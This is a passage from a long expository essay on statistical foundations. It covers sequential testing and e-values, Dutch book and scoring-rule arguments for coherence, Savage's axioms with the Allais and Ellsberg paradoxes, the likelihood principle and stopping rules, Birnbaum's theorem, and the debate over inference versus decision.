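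The buyer's product of likelihood ratios does solve it. If the batch is good, the average multiplier at each inspection is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. So the buyer can drop the lower limit, inspect for as long as she likes and reject the batch if the product ever reaches 20. Her Type I error rate is at most 5%, whatever her reasons for stopping.

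The alternative can combine several defect rates. For example, she could put half her initial unit on 40% and half on 20%. After three defective parts the two halves have grown by factors of 64 and 8, so she has 36 units. The weights resemble a prior, and she may well base them on her opinions, but the Type I guarantee holds even if she chooses them badly. Bad weights only make her take longer to detect a bad batch.

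*Peeking at A/B Tests* (Johari, Koomen and colleagues, 2017) describes always-valid p-values built from a mixture of this kind for Optimizely, which sells software for online experiments. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes related tests at Netflix, which uses them to spot faults in new software while only a small share of traffic runs on it. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar method in Adobe's platform. Spotify chose group-sequential tests instead. *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* (Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2023) explains that these tests had more power because Spotify's data arrived in batches.

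Statisticians now call a quantity an e-value if it is never negative and its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If a second research team runs a study because the first one looked promising, it can multiply its e-value by the first team's. Ordinary p-values do not combine this simply when the decision to continue depends on the earlier result. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) is a book-length treatment of the subject.

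In *Beyond Neyman–Pearson* (2024), Peter Grünwald used e-values to bring losses back into testing. He considered a researcher who learns only after seeing the data which actions she can take and how large a loss each would cause if the null hypothesis were true. If she never takes an action whose loss under the null hypothesis exceeds her e-value, her average loss under that hypothesis is at most one unit. This is a bound on risk in Wald's sense, and it holds without a prior.

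### Why this part succeeded

A plausible explanation is that sequential testing saved something people could count, such as shells, parts or patients, and required its users to state only error rates, not utilities or personal priors. Wald's account of the secrecy supports this, since the committee's two reasons were that the procedure saved observations and was simple. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald told investigators that they were free to decide what risks of a wrong decision they could accept. The British statistician George Barnard gave a further reason in 1946, in a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote. Experimenters could use any plausible guess about the true results to save work, and a wrong guess would affect only the amount of work, not the validity of the results.

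We can test the explanation against a method that offered similar savings but required different inputs. In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed stopping a medical trial at the point that would minimize the expected number of patients who receive the worse treatment, including those treated after the trial. His rule used a uniform prior, so investigators did not have to state a personal one, but they did have to estimate how many future patients the result would affect. The rule did not fix the Type I error rate. Few trials adopted it, while Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries became standard. This fits the explanation, but we can't tell whether investigators avoided the rule because it required an extra estimate or because it lacked an error guarantee, which regulators came to require.

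Low cost and known error rates were not always enough to get sequential testing adopted, however. Wojton and colleagues found that the US Department of Defense, whose predecessors had commissioned the method, underuses it in its own testing. There were exceptions, such as *Pershing II Follow-On Test* (Willard, 1984), an army study on using sequential analysis to shrink a missile test. But defence planners often fix the number of test runs and the resources early and write them into a master plan, and the option to end a test early is of limited use once the money and the test range are committed. Scoring a run can also take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about what a run showed.

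Sequential testing still requires judgements about consequences. The buyer had to decide that 10% and 40% were the defect rates worth telling apart, and that rejecting a good batch should be the rarer mistake. But she did not have to express these judgements as losses or a prior, and in most fields testers can take the 5% error rate from convention. Companies that run always-valid tests do choose weights that resemble a prior, usually as a default in the software. Practitioners seem willing to use such weights when a poor choice lengthens the test but does not raise its error rate.

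## Coherence: the betting argument and Savage's axioms

De Finetti and Savage, unlike Wald, held that a reasonable person has probabilities for the states of the world, even if she has never put numbers on them. De Finetti argued for this from the prices at which she would bet, and Savage from her preferences among options with uncertain results.

### The betting argument

Suppose one ticket pays 1 unit if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 unit if it does not. Someone is willing to pay 0.60 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If she buys both, she spends 1.10 and gets back exactly 1, so she loses 0.10 whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to her but together guarantee a loss. If she must also sell tickets at her stated prices, she can lose by setting them too low. At 0.40 and 0.50, an opponent can buy both tickets from her for 0.90 and collect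 1.

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, divides the argument into four premises:

1. A person's degree of belief in an event equals her price for a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens, and she will buy or sell at that price.
2. If her prices violate the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book consisting of bets at those prices.
3. If there is such a Dutch book, she is open to a loss whatever happens.
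4. Anyone open to such a loss is irrational.

Premise 2 is a theorem, proved one axiom at a time. Probabilities cannot be negative. If she prices a ticket at −0.10, she will pay someone 0.10 to take it, and it can never cost him anything. A certain event must have probability 1. If she prices a ticket on a certain event at 0.90, she will sell it for 0.90 and then pay out 1. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up. Suppose she prices a ticket on a home win at 0.30, one on a draw at 0.20, and one on "home win or draw" at 0.60. An opponent buys the two separate tickets from her and sells her the combined one. The payouts cancel, and she loses 0.10.

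John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if her prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. At such prices every bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does every finite set of bets, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain. As Hájek points out, the argument needs this result, because the guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them avoids it.

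De Finetti extended the argument to conditional bets, which yields Bayes' theorem. The buyer who inspects two parts gives a good batch a prior probability of 0.8. Her price is 0.24 for a ticket on finding exactly one defective part, and 0.144 for a ticket on the batch being good and her finding exactly one defective part. If she is also offered a ticket on the batch being good, with a refund unless she finds exactly one defective part, her price must be 0.144/0.24 = 0.6, which is her posterior probability after finding exactly one. If she would pay 0.7, an opponent can sell her this ticket and 0.7 of a ticket on finding exactly one defective part, and buy from her the ticket on both events. She then loses 0.024 in every case.

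All these prices date from before the inspection, so we need a further argument to show that she should move to 0.6 once she has found the defective part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this argument to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's argument, an opponent who places bets at two different times can guarantee a profit from anyone who plans in advance to move to some other figure.

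### Testing the premises

The price someone will pay for a bet can be a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble for it at bad odds. Hájek also describes a person who thinks that if the CIA were spying on her, she would probably never know. She should still pay a high price for a ticket that wins if she knows the CIA is spying on her and is refunded if the CIA is not spying, because once she finds out that the refund does not apply, she knows about the spying and has won.

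De Finetti came to share some of these doubts. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he worried that the value of money is not proportional to its amount, and that people who face a bookmaker have reason to hide their real opinions. He later preferred a scoring rule, in which a person states a number q for an event and incurs a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is lowest when q is her actual probability, so she gains nothing by misstating it.

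Scoring also supports coherence without any opponent. If she states 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain, her total penalty is 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. If she had stated 0.55 and 0.45, it would have been 0.405 or 0.605. Her original numbers are therefore dominated, in the same sense as Wald's inadmissible rules. This argument still assumes that she minds penalties in proportion to their size. The bets could use utility instead of money, but Hájek notes that the usual way of defining utility starts from preferences and already produces probabilities, which would make the bets redundant.

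The demand that she take either side of a bet is harder to defend. Many people would pay at most 0.40 for a ticket on rain and would sell one for no less than 0.60. Others would decline to bet at all. Some defenders imagine a person who has to post prices and let an opponent choose the side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the prices it is prudent to post need not match her beliefs, and that people are rarely in that position. Incoherent prices also create opportunities for a sure gain. If someone buys the tickets for and against rain from her at 0.60 and 0.50, she makes 0.10 whatever the weather. Hájek has shown that the argument can answer this last objection if it assumes that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

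Bets that are fair separately may also be unacceptable together. The encyclopedia describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for bus fare. He might take either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but he would not take both and risk walking home. The proof of the addition rule for probabilities combines several bets, so it fails for him unless the payoffs are in units whose values add.

The argument seems strongest for a bookmaker, who posts prices and trades at them. For everyone else, there is a more modest reading, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who sketched the argument in 1926, and in which the loss only illustrates an inconsistency. A ticket on "home win or draw" pays exactly what the two separate tickets pay together, yet the person in the example values the single ticket at 0.60 and the pair at 0.50. That looks like a fault even if nobody ever exploits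 it. But the fault is in how she evaluates bets, and a critic can still ask why beliefs should be tied to bets.

### Savage's axioms

Savage started from preferences among acts in general. An act leads to a consequence in each state of the world, and the person does not know which state is true. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

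| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's ordering axiom has two parts. Completeness requires that, for any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, she ranks f at least as high as h. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each trade from one to the next until she is back to the option she started with, having lost the fees.

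Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, a person's preference between them should depend only on what they yield if the event does happen. For example, if two acts both leave a cook with a five-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten, she can choose between them by supposing that the egg is good.

The remaining axioms are more technical. Her ranking of consequences must not depend on the state, and her view of which of two events is more probable must not depend on the size of the prize. She must prefer at least one consequence to another. It must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing an act's consequence in that event would not reverse a strict preference. This requires infinitely many states, which she can supply by imagining long runs of coin tosses. A final axiom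 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

If her preferences satisfy the axioms, Savage's representation theorem says that there are a probability P and a utility U such that she ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

Σ P(s) · U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · U(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s and become integrals when there are infinitely many. Only one P will do. U is fixed except for its zero and its unit, like a scale of temperature.

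The proof derives numerical probabilities from comparisons. Suppose she regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally probable. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than if one of 614 chosen sequences comes up, but would prefer the sequences if there were 615 of them, then her probability of rain is about 0.60. More tosses make the figure as exact as one likes. Once she has probabilities, her choices among gambles with known chances determine her utilities.

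P is unique only if the value of a consequence is the same in every state. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it does not, Savage's theorem assigns rain a probability of 1/2. But she would make the same choices if she thought rain had a probability of 1/3 and valued every prize twice as much on a rainy day. We can't tell from her choices which is true. Lecam (1977) raised a related objection in *A Note on Metastatistics*, using the example of life insurance, where the value of a payout may depend on whether the buyer is dead or alive.

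In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990), a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, was impressed that axioms about preferences, scoring rules, and comparisons with a standard such as a fair lottery all yield probabilities. He knew of no axioms that yield the confidence measures of frequentist statistics. But the different starting points seem to share a disputed assumption, which makes their agreement less impressive. A single two-sided price, a single stated number and an exact match with a lottery each require a person to settle on one figure, much as completeness requires her to rank any two acts.

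### Allais's choices and Ellsberg's urn

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to challenge theories of this kind. Savage restated the choices as a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

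Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and gamble 4's prize is much larger. No utilities fit both preferences. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of 500,000 be 1, and that of 2,500,000 be u. Preferring gamble 1 requires 1 > 0.10u + 0.89, so u must be below 1.1. Preferring gamble 4 requires 0.10u > 0.11, so u must be above 1.1.

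Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he had first made these choices himself and still felt their attraction. He then reasoned that his choice makes no difference in either pair if the ticket is numbered 12 or higher. If it is numbered 11 or lower, both pairs offer the same choice between 500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of 2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, which he thought corrected an error.

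His reply shows that a person can endorse the sure-thing principle on reflection, but not that she must. A defender of the original choices can say that drawing ticket 1 is worse under gamble 2 than under gamble 4, because under gamble 2 she would have given up a certain fortune. If that disappointment counts as part of the consequence, her choices no longer violate the axiom. But if we can redescribe consequences this freely, the axiom no longer seems to rule out any choices.

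Daniel Ellsberg attacked the theory's account of belief in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win 100 dollars, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If red has a probability of 1/3, the first preference implies that black has a probability below 1/3. The second implies that black has a probability above 1/3, because yellow wins in both bets. These people prefer bets with known chances, and no single set of probabilities represents their choices.

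Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept to their choices even after comparing them with the axioms. These choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only by adding a prize on yellow to both sides. Savage's correction of his Allais choices is therefore weaker evidence for the principle than it looks on its own.

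### Weaker axioms

Other critics doubted that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, a requirement called completeness. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. He dropped the axiom for gambles with known probabilities and showed that a utility function could still assign higher expected utility to the preferred gamble whenever a person has a preference. But several functions may do this, and a gamble with higher expected utility is no longer necessarily preferred. The same axiom is now at issue in arguments about whether advanced AI agents must maximize expected utility.

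In the same year, Wald's collaborator Jacob Wolfowitz disputed that axioms of consistent decision oblige a statistician to be a Bayesian. The completeness axiom is an obvious one to question, because a statistician has to choose only one procedure for the problem at hand and can do so without ranking all the ones she rejects.

Le Cam proved a version of the betting argument that does not assume completeness. A challenger asks a statistician which of two events she would rather bet on, for as many pairs as he likes, and she may decline to answer. He then chooses stakes for bets on the preferences she has stated. She can avoid a sure loss as long as at least one probability function agrees with all her answers. Many functions may agree with them, and the argument does not require her to choose one.

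Peter Walley built a general theory of statistics on this idea in 1991. He gave each uncertain quantity a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and allowed a gap between them. Sets of probabilities can represent such prices. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, while that of red is exactly 1/3. Someone who compares bets by their lowest probability of winning will make Ellsberg's choices, preferring red to black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). Walley's theory does not require this cautious rule, and lets a person choose either bet when which one is better depends on which probability in her set is used.

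Lindley rejected upper and lower probabilities because they give no unique recommendation. Like Wald's theory, they produce only a class of acceptable procedures, which is a real drawback for someone who has to act. But a unique answer is useful only if the probabilities behind it mean something. When a person has no view on whether black balls outnumber yellow ones, a theory that requires her to pick a single probability may hide her ignorance.

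### Small worlds

Savage's theory requires a list of states, each of which settles everything relevant to the decision. Applied strictly, it would require a person to choose a single plan for her whole life after considering every possible future. Savage thought this ridiculous, and said people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way. He proposed applying the theory to small, isolated problems, or "small worlds", but he could give no general rule for choosing them.

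The batch problem is a very small world. The buyer assumes that either 10% or 40% of the parts are defective and that the inspected parts came from the batch at random. She also treats "accepting a bad batch" as a consequence with a fixed loss of 10. In a larger world it is a gamble, because the loss depends on which machines the parts go into and whether a customer complains. Probabilities and losses chosen for the small world may not fit the larger one.

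Lindley accepted that judgements in a small world can look incoherent in a larger one. He proposed enlarging the world by adding data or parameters, then testing the old model against the new alternatives by the ordinary rules of probability. He thought the statistician should keep the old model and accept a surprising result if nothing in the larger world makes that result more probable. This works once someone has thought of the alternatives, but it doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for those nobody has thought of yet.

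Lecam doubted that many scientific problems have a list of states. The states are clear if the question is whether Madison or Hamilton wrote a passage in the *Federalist Papers*, but he could not say what they are if the question is whether a virus, one mutation or two successive mutations cause cancer. He argued that scientists have only theories or models for such questions, and that two contradictory theories may both adequately describe some of the same phenomena. Such theories need not form a set of events of which exactly one is true. Lecam conceded that Wald's theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover what to do when the data suggest a theory that the statistician had not listed. But Wald did not claim to cover all of a person's uncertainty.

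Another difficulty is that the axioms require the cook in Savage's omelette example to rank all 36 ways of assigning one of the six consequences to each of the two states, not just the three acts he listed. One of these acts gives her a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

Lecam nonetheless thought the theorem beautiful, because it derives exact numbers from purely qualitative assumptions. He also agreed that preferences that fit no probability have "rather disagreeable properties", but he denied that much follows for statistics. Statisticians seldom have to express a whole range of opinions about a parameter, and the few comparisons they make usually fit many different probabilities. He considered it a dogma that a real person should rank everything because an ideal person could. The theorems of frequentist statistics remain true in any case.

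He also complained that one cannot tell from a probability how firmly a person holds it or where it came from. Suppose a statistician reports that her density for an unknown proportion θ is proportional to θ¹⁰⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. She may have started with a flat prior and seen 100 successes in 200 trials, or she may hold this opinion without having run any trials. De Finetti's theorem on exchangeable observations connects such opinions to data, but a reader cannot tell from the density alone which case applies. The objection matters more for scientific reports than for choices. Two people with the same density and the same utilities should make the same bets on θ, but a reader who wants the evidence also needs the prior and the data.

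## Where coherence conflicts with ordinary statistical methods

Savage meant his theory of coherent preference to justify the tests and estimates that statisticians used in 1954. He realized only later that the theory contradicts several of them.

### Savage's plan and where it broke

Early in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage granted that the frequentists' procedures had been widely successful. Anyone who overthrew the frequentist view, he wrote, must either discredit those procedures or show that they were mostly consistent with the alternative. He hoped to do the latter. Giocoli reconstructs his plan in five steps:

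1. Derive personal probability and expected utility from axioms about preference.
2. Present and defend Wald's minimax rule, which picks the procedure with the smallest worst risk.
3. Reinterpret that rule for people who have personal probabilities.
4. Use it to recast estimation and testing as choices among acts.
5. Replace it with the maximization of expected utility.

The third step looks odd, since people who have probabilities should not need the minimax rule. Savage's reasons were that personal probabilities are often vague and that statistics usually serves groups whose members disagree. For such groups, he proposed choosing the act that minimizes the largest sacrifice any member makes, judged by that member's own probabilities.

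Suppose the buyer and her colleague must agree on whether to accept a batch without inspecting it. She gives it a 0.8 probability of being good, and he gives it 0.5. The loss is 10 for accepting a bad batch and 5 for rejecting a good one. She prefers to accept, and rejecting would raise her expected loss by 2. He prefers to reject, and accepting would raise his by 2.5. If they choose at random, accepting with probability 4/9, each has an expected loss about 1.1 higher than under their preferred choice. Savage thought such a compromise might appeal to a group, though he did not claim that every group should adopt it.

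The plan failed at the fourth step. Savage partly succeeded with point estimation, where the act is to name a single number, but not with interval estimation, which reports a range of values. He argued that if someone has to act on a single best number, a statement of its accuracy could at most satisfy her "idle curiosity". Giocoli calls this failure a fatal blow to the project and notes that the book ends abruptly, without a conclusion.

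By 1961 Savage had given up on the minimax rule. He explained that he had written *The Foundations of Statistics* while still too strongly influenced by the frequentist tradition. By 1972 he thought frequentist methods could at best succeed approximately and by accident, and he listed minimax rules and almost all tests based on tail areas, including p-values, among the ill-founded ones.

Savage wrote that for one device after another his book admits that justification "has not been found". Giocoli takes the preface to make the stronger claim that no justification could be found. A failed search does not establish that claim, which needs an argument that coherence and the standard methods conflict. The likelihood principle supplies one. Savage did not know of the principle when he wrote the first edition, and he later said that it alone had led him to take Bayesian statistics seriously.

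### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about a parameter is contained in the likelihood function, so two experiments on the same parameter provide the same evidence about it if their likelihood functions are proportional.

Suppose a statistician tosses a coin and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with the third tail on the last toss. She wants to know whether the coin is fair or favours heads. She may have planned either to toss it 12 times or to stop at the third tail. Let θ be the probability of heads.

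| Plan | Probability of 9 heads and 3 tails | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ | 0.073 |
| Stop at the third tail | 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ | 0.033 |

The p-values differ because each plan allows different results more extreme than the actual one. Under the first plan, these are 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses. These and the actual result make up 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences from a fair coin. Under the second plan, the more extreme results are those in which the third tail comes on the thirteenth toss or later. These and the actual result are the cases with at most two tails in the first 11 tosses, or 67 of 2,048 equally likely sequences. The result is significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

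The first likelihood is four times the second for every θ. This factor cancels in Bayes' theorem, so the plan makes no difference to a coherent person's posterior. If she starts with all values of θ equally probable, her posterior probability that the coin favours tails is 0.046 under either plan. (The plan could matter if it told her something about the coin, for instance because a knowledgeable colleague had chosen it.)

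Each p-value equals a posterior probability that the coin favours tails, but only if the values of θ are weighted differently for each plan. The weights are 1/θ for the first plan and 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for the second, and neither is a true probability distribution, because the total is infinite. To agree with both p-values, she would have to change her opinion of the coin according to when she planned to stop tossing it. This is a clear example of the accidental agreement that Savage described.

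Unbiased estimates, which equal the true value on average over repeated samples, also depend on the plan. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962), the record of a 1959 London meeting, the statistician Maurice Bartlett discussed an experiment with 6 successes in 100 trials. The unbiased estimate of the success rate is 6/100 if the number of trials was fixed, and 5/99 if the experimenter stopped at the sixth success. Confidence intervals and Type I error rates also depend on the plan, because they depend on the probabilities of data that did not occur.

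### The dispute over stopping rules

The difference matters most when an experimenter stops because of what she has seen. In a trial with five looks, a p-value of 0.03 at the last look, calculated as if there had been no earlier ones, is significant under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but not under Pocock's. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle draws the same conclusion from the data in both cases. She may still care about the stopping rule when she plans the trial, since it affects how many patients she will need.

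At the London meeting, Peter Armitage, who later calculated how repeated looks at the data inflate error rates, counted this against Bayesian methods. Of a man who stops only when the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". A person who keeps sampling is sure to reach significance eventually in an ordinary test, and he asked whether she could not be just as sure of pushing the true value far into the tail of a posterior distribution.

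Savage answered that this was impossible under any interpretation. He described an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn, with replacement, multiplies the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To push the ratio above 10, a zealot must at some point have drawn three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, his chance of ever succeeding is 1/27. In general, as with Ville's gambler, he has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever raising the odds tenfold in favour of a false hypothesis.

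This answers Armitage for two definite hypotheses, but only partly for an unknown mean. If the prior is spread smoothly around zero and the true mean is exactly zero, an experimenter who continues long enough is certain to reach a point where zero lies far out in the tail of the posterior. Savage's limit doesn't rule this out, because it holds on average over the prior, and a smooth prior gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero. If she thinks the mean might be exactly zero, she can give that value some probability of its own, and the limit then covers that case too.

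Suppose 10,000 readings with a standard deviation of one have an average of 0.02. The two-sided p-value for a mean of zero is 0.046, which counts against zero. But a Bayesian who gives zero a prior probability of one half, and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with standard deviation one, ends with a posterior probability of 0.93 for zero. This happens because the prior gives a probability of less than 1% to the interval from 0 to 0.04, where the mean probably lies if it isn't zero. David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudged the issue, and that using it addressed a different question from whether the data were consistent with zero.

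Savage conceded that this kind of prior often misrepresents a person's opinion, and that Bayesians did not yet have models for most of the problems that tests address. But he thought that one unsuitable prior was not a good enough reason to adopt a procedure that fits no prior at all. I. J. Good suggested a prior that rises without limit near zero, which would give more weight to very small effects.

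One dissenter, George Barnard, had first proposed in 1947 that stopping rules are irrelevant. He persuaded Savage, who recalled that in 1952 he had thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could advance an idea so wrong, but that he could now scarcely believe anyone resisted it. By 1959 Barnard had narrowed his claim. He said the stopping rule is irrelevant when a statistician compares hypotheses that each give definite probabilities to the data. But when she has one hypothesis and has not yet specified any alternatives, she cannot apply Bayes' theorem, and the stopping rule matters. For example, if someone tested for extrasensory perception until the result was significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long it took. Savage replied that the alternatives in this example are fairly clear, since any real ability would raise the score, but he granted that people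 are often vague even about what the possibilities are.

Barnard's restriction seems reasonable because the case for ignoring the stopping rule depends on a likelihood function. A scientist checking whether her only model is badly wrong may not have a likelihood function for the alternatives.

### Why a coherent person need not randomize

Fisher regarded the random order of the teacups as the basis of his test, because it gives a woman with no ability a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score however she guesses. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle uses only the order in which the cups actually came and ignores the other 69 possible orders.

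Coherence gives a Bayesian no reason to randomize an experiment. If she chooses between two designs by tossing a coin, her expected loss is the average of theirs, so it cannot be lower than that of the better design. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics: Are There Any?*, noted that a Bayesian can therefore randomize only among designs she considers equally good, and then has no reason to do so. He knew Bayesians who randomized their experiments anyway, as Fisher advised, and thought this inconsistent with their axioms.

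The argument against randomizing assumes one person who trusts her own judgement. If a doctor assigns treatments herself, a reader may suspect that she gave the new drug to the healthier patients, and must form an opinion about how she chose. Random assignment makes this unnecessary. The American statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1978 that it simplifies a Bayesian analysis for much the same reason. So a Bayesian can have good practical reasons to randomize, but they come from the limits of her model and the need to persuade others, which Savage's axioms leave out.

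### Birnbaum's theorem

A frequentist can avoid all these conclusions by rejecting priors. But in 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that she would still have to accept the likelihood principle if she accepted two other principles that many frequentists found natural.

A statistic is sufficient if, once its value is known, the rest of the data have the same probabilities whatever the parameter is. Under Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, two results of an experiment provide the same evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic. Under his conditionality principle, an experimenter who tosses a coin to choose between two experiments has the same evidence as if she had run the chosen one without the toss. For example, if the toss gave her a crude instrument instead of a precise one, she should report the accuracy of the crude one.

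The tosses above illustrate the proof. Suppose a second, fair coin decides whether the statistician makes 12 tosses or stops at the third tail. She could get 9 heads and 3 tails under either plan in this combined experiment. If we learn only that she got this result, the probability that she used the first plan is 220/275 = 0.8, whatever θ is. A statistic that reports the plan and the result, but omits the plan when the result is 9 heads and 3 tails, is therefore sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, this result provides the same evidence in the combined experiment under either plan. By the conditionality principle, it provides the same evidence as it would if she had simply adopted that plan from the start. So the result provides the same evidence in the two original experiments, although the p-values differ. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

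Critics have attacked the way the proof combines the sufficiency and conditionality principles. James Durbin proposed in 1970 that a statistician should condition only on facts that the most condensed sufficient statistic preserves. That statistic drops the plan, so the proof can no longer condition on it and the last step fails. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in 2014 that the proof is unsound for a frequentist, because the sufficiency step judges the result by its probabilities in the combined experiment, while the conditionality step uses its probabilities in the experiment actually run. A frequentist cannot use both for one result. Greg Gandenberger published a new proof in 2015 meant to avoid such objections.

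The likelihood principle does follow from the sufficiency and conditionality principles if both hold without restriction, as Birnbaum stated them. It is still an open question whether the usual reasons for accepting the two principles support versions that strong. A frequentist can report the accuracy of the instrument she used without agreeing to ignore the sampling plan whenever a sufficient statistic omits it. The theorem is therefore a challenge to her position, but it does not prove that she is inconsistent.

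Birnbaum himself turned away from the likelihood principle. In *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (1977), he preferred what he called the confidence concept. It requires that a method rarely find strong evidence for one hypothesis over another when the second is true, and find it much more often when the first is true.

### Whether science decides or infers

Another way to resist Savage is to deny that scientists make decisions. Fisher took this position in 1955, writing that "in inductive inference we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments". He thought nobody could foresee the consequences of a scientific advance, and that research adds to public knowledge so that many people can pursue many different aims.

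In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey distinguished decisions from conclusions. A decision is a choice to act for now as if something were true, given the stakes in a particular situation. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept only on strong evidence and keep until unusually strong evidence turns up against it. A manager might sensibly decide to use a new process even when the evidence is too weak to justify any conclusion.

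Savage had already argued that inference is a kind of action. In his 1958 lecture, he said that science has goals and that mistakes in pursuing them cause losses, however subtle. Cox described a related view, that a scientist who draws an inference is deciding to make a certain kind of statement. But he pointed out that decision theory starts with a given list of possible decisions, while a main problem of inference is to work out which statements are useful and what they mean.

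Birnbaum developed the distinction with two examples. A manufacturer who rejects a batch of lamps decides to keep it off the market. A geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked decides that the evidence for a link is strong. She has not committed to any particular action, and her colleagues need the test's error rates to interpret her result.

He used this distinction against an argument by Savage and Lindley. Suppose a scientist is indifferent between a test with a Type I error rate of 0.1 and a Type II error rate of 0, and another with these rates reversed. Savage and Lindley assumed that she would be equally content to choose between them by tossing a coin, which makes both overall error rates 0.05. If she extends this reasoning to all tests, her preferences match those of someone with a prior and a loss for each error.

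Birnbaum said that in some genetic research he would violate this assumption. A test with both error rates at 0.05 always yields fairly strong evidence, since each verdict is 19 times as probable when it is right as when it is wrong. Each of the other two tests yields either conclusive evidence or a verdict only 10 times as probable when it is right as when it is wrong. A geneticist who has strong evidence for the positions of all but one of a group of genes may want a guarantee of strong evidence for the last. If her evidence for the others is conclusive, she may prefer to risk weaker evidence for a chance at conclusive evidence.

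A decision theorist can account for these preferences by treating the strength of the published evidence as the consequence. The coin and the single test then lead to different consequences, and the geneticist need not be incoherent. But the original argument described each test only by its two error rates, and Birnbaum's objection to that argument still applies.

Kiefer, a frequentist who worked in Wald's tradition, doubted that the distinction between inference and decision was a sound basis for statistics. He argued that a scientist who reports weak evidence is at an early stage of a long investigation, and someone will have to decide what to do next. He thought that decision theory covers the simple cases, but that nobody had found a theory for the usual case, in which the scientist cannot list all the possible explanations in advance. He mainly criticized strict subjective Bayesianism.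 The axioms of coherence allow any prior, so they don't determine which procedure a scientist should use. A Bayesian had called it "lame, lame, lame" that a scientist's confidence should depend on the procedure she used, but Kiefer thought it just as lame that her conclusion should depend on her personal prior.

### One report for readers with different losses

Even if publishing a result is an act, we still have to decide whose losses should determine what is published. Suppose an inspector finds one defective part among two and publishes the result for several buyers. One buyer has a prior probability of 0.8 for a good batch and the losses of 10 and 5 used above, so she should reject. Another has the same prior but loses 5 from either mistake. His expected loss is 2 if he accepts and 3 if he rejects, so he should accept. A report containing only the word "reject" misleads him, even if publishing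 it is the best act for the inspector.

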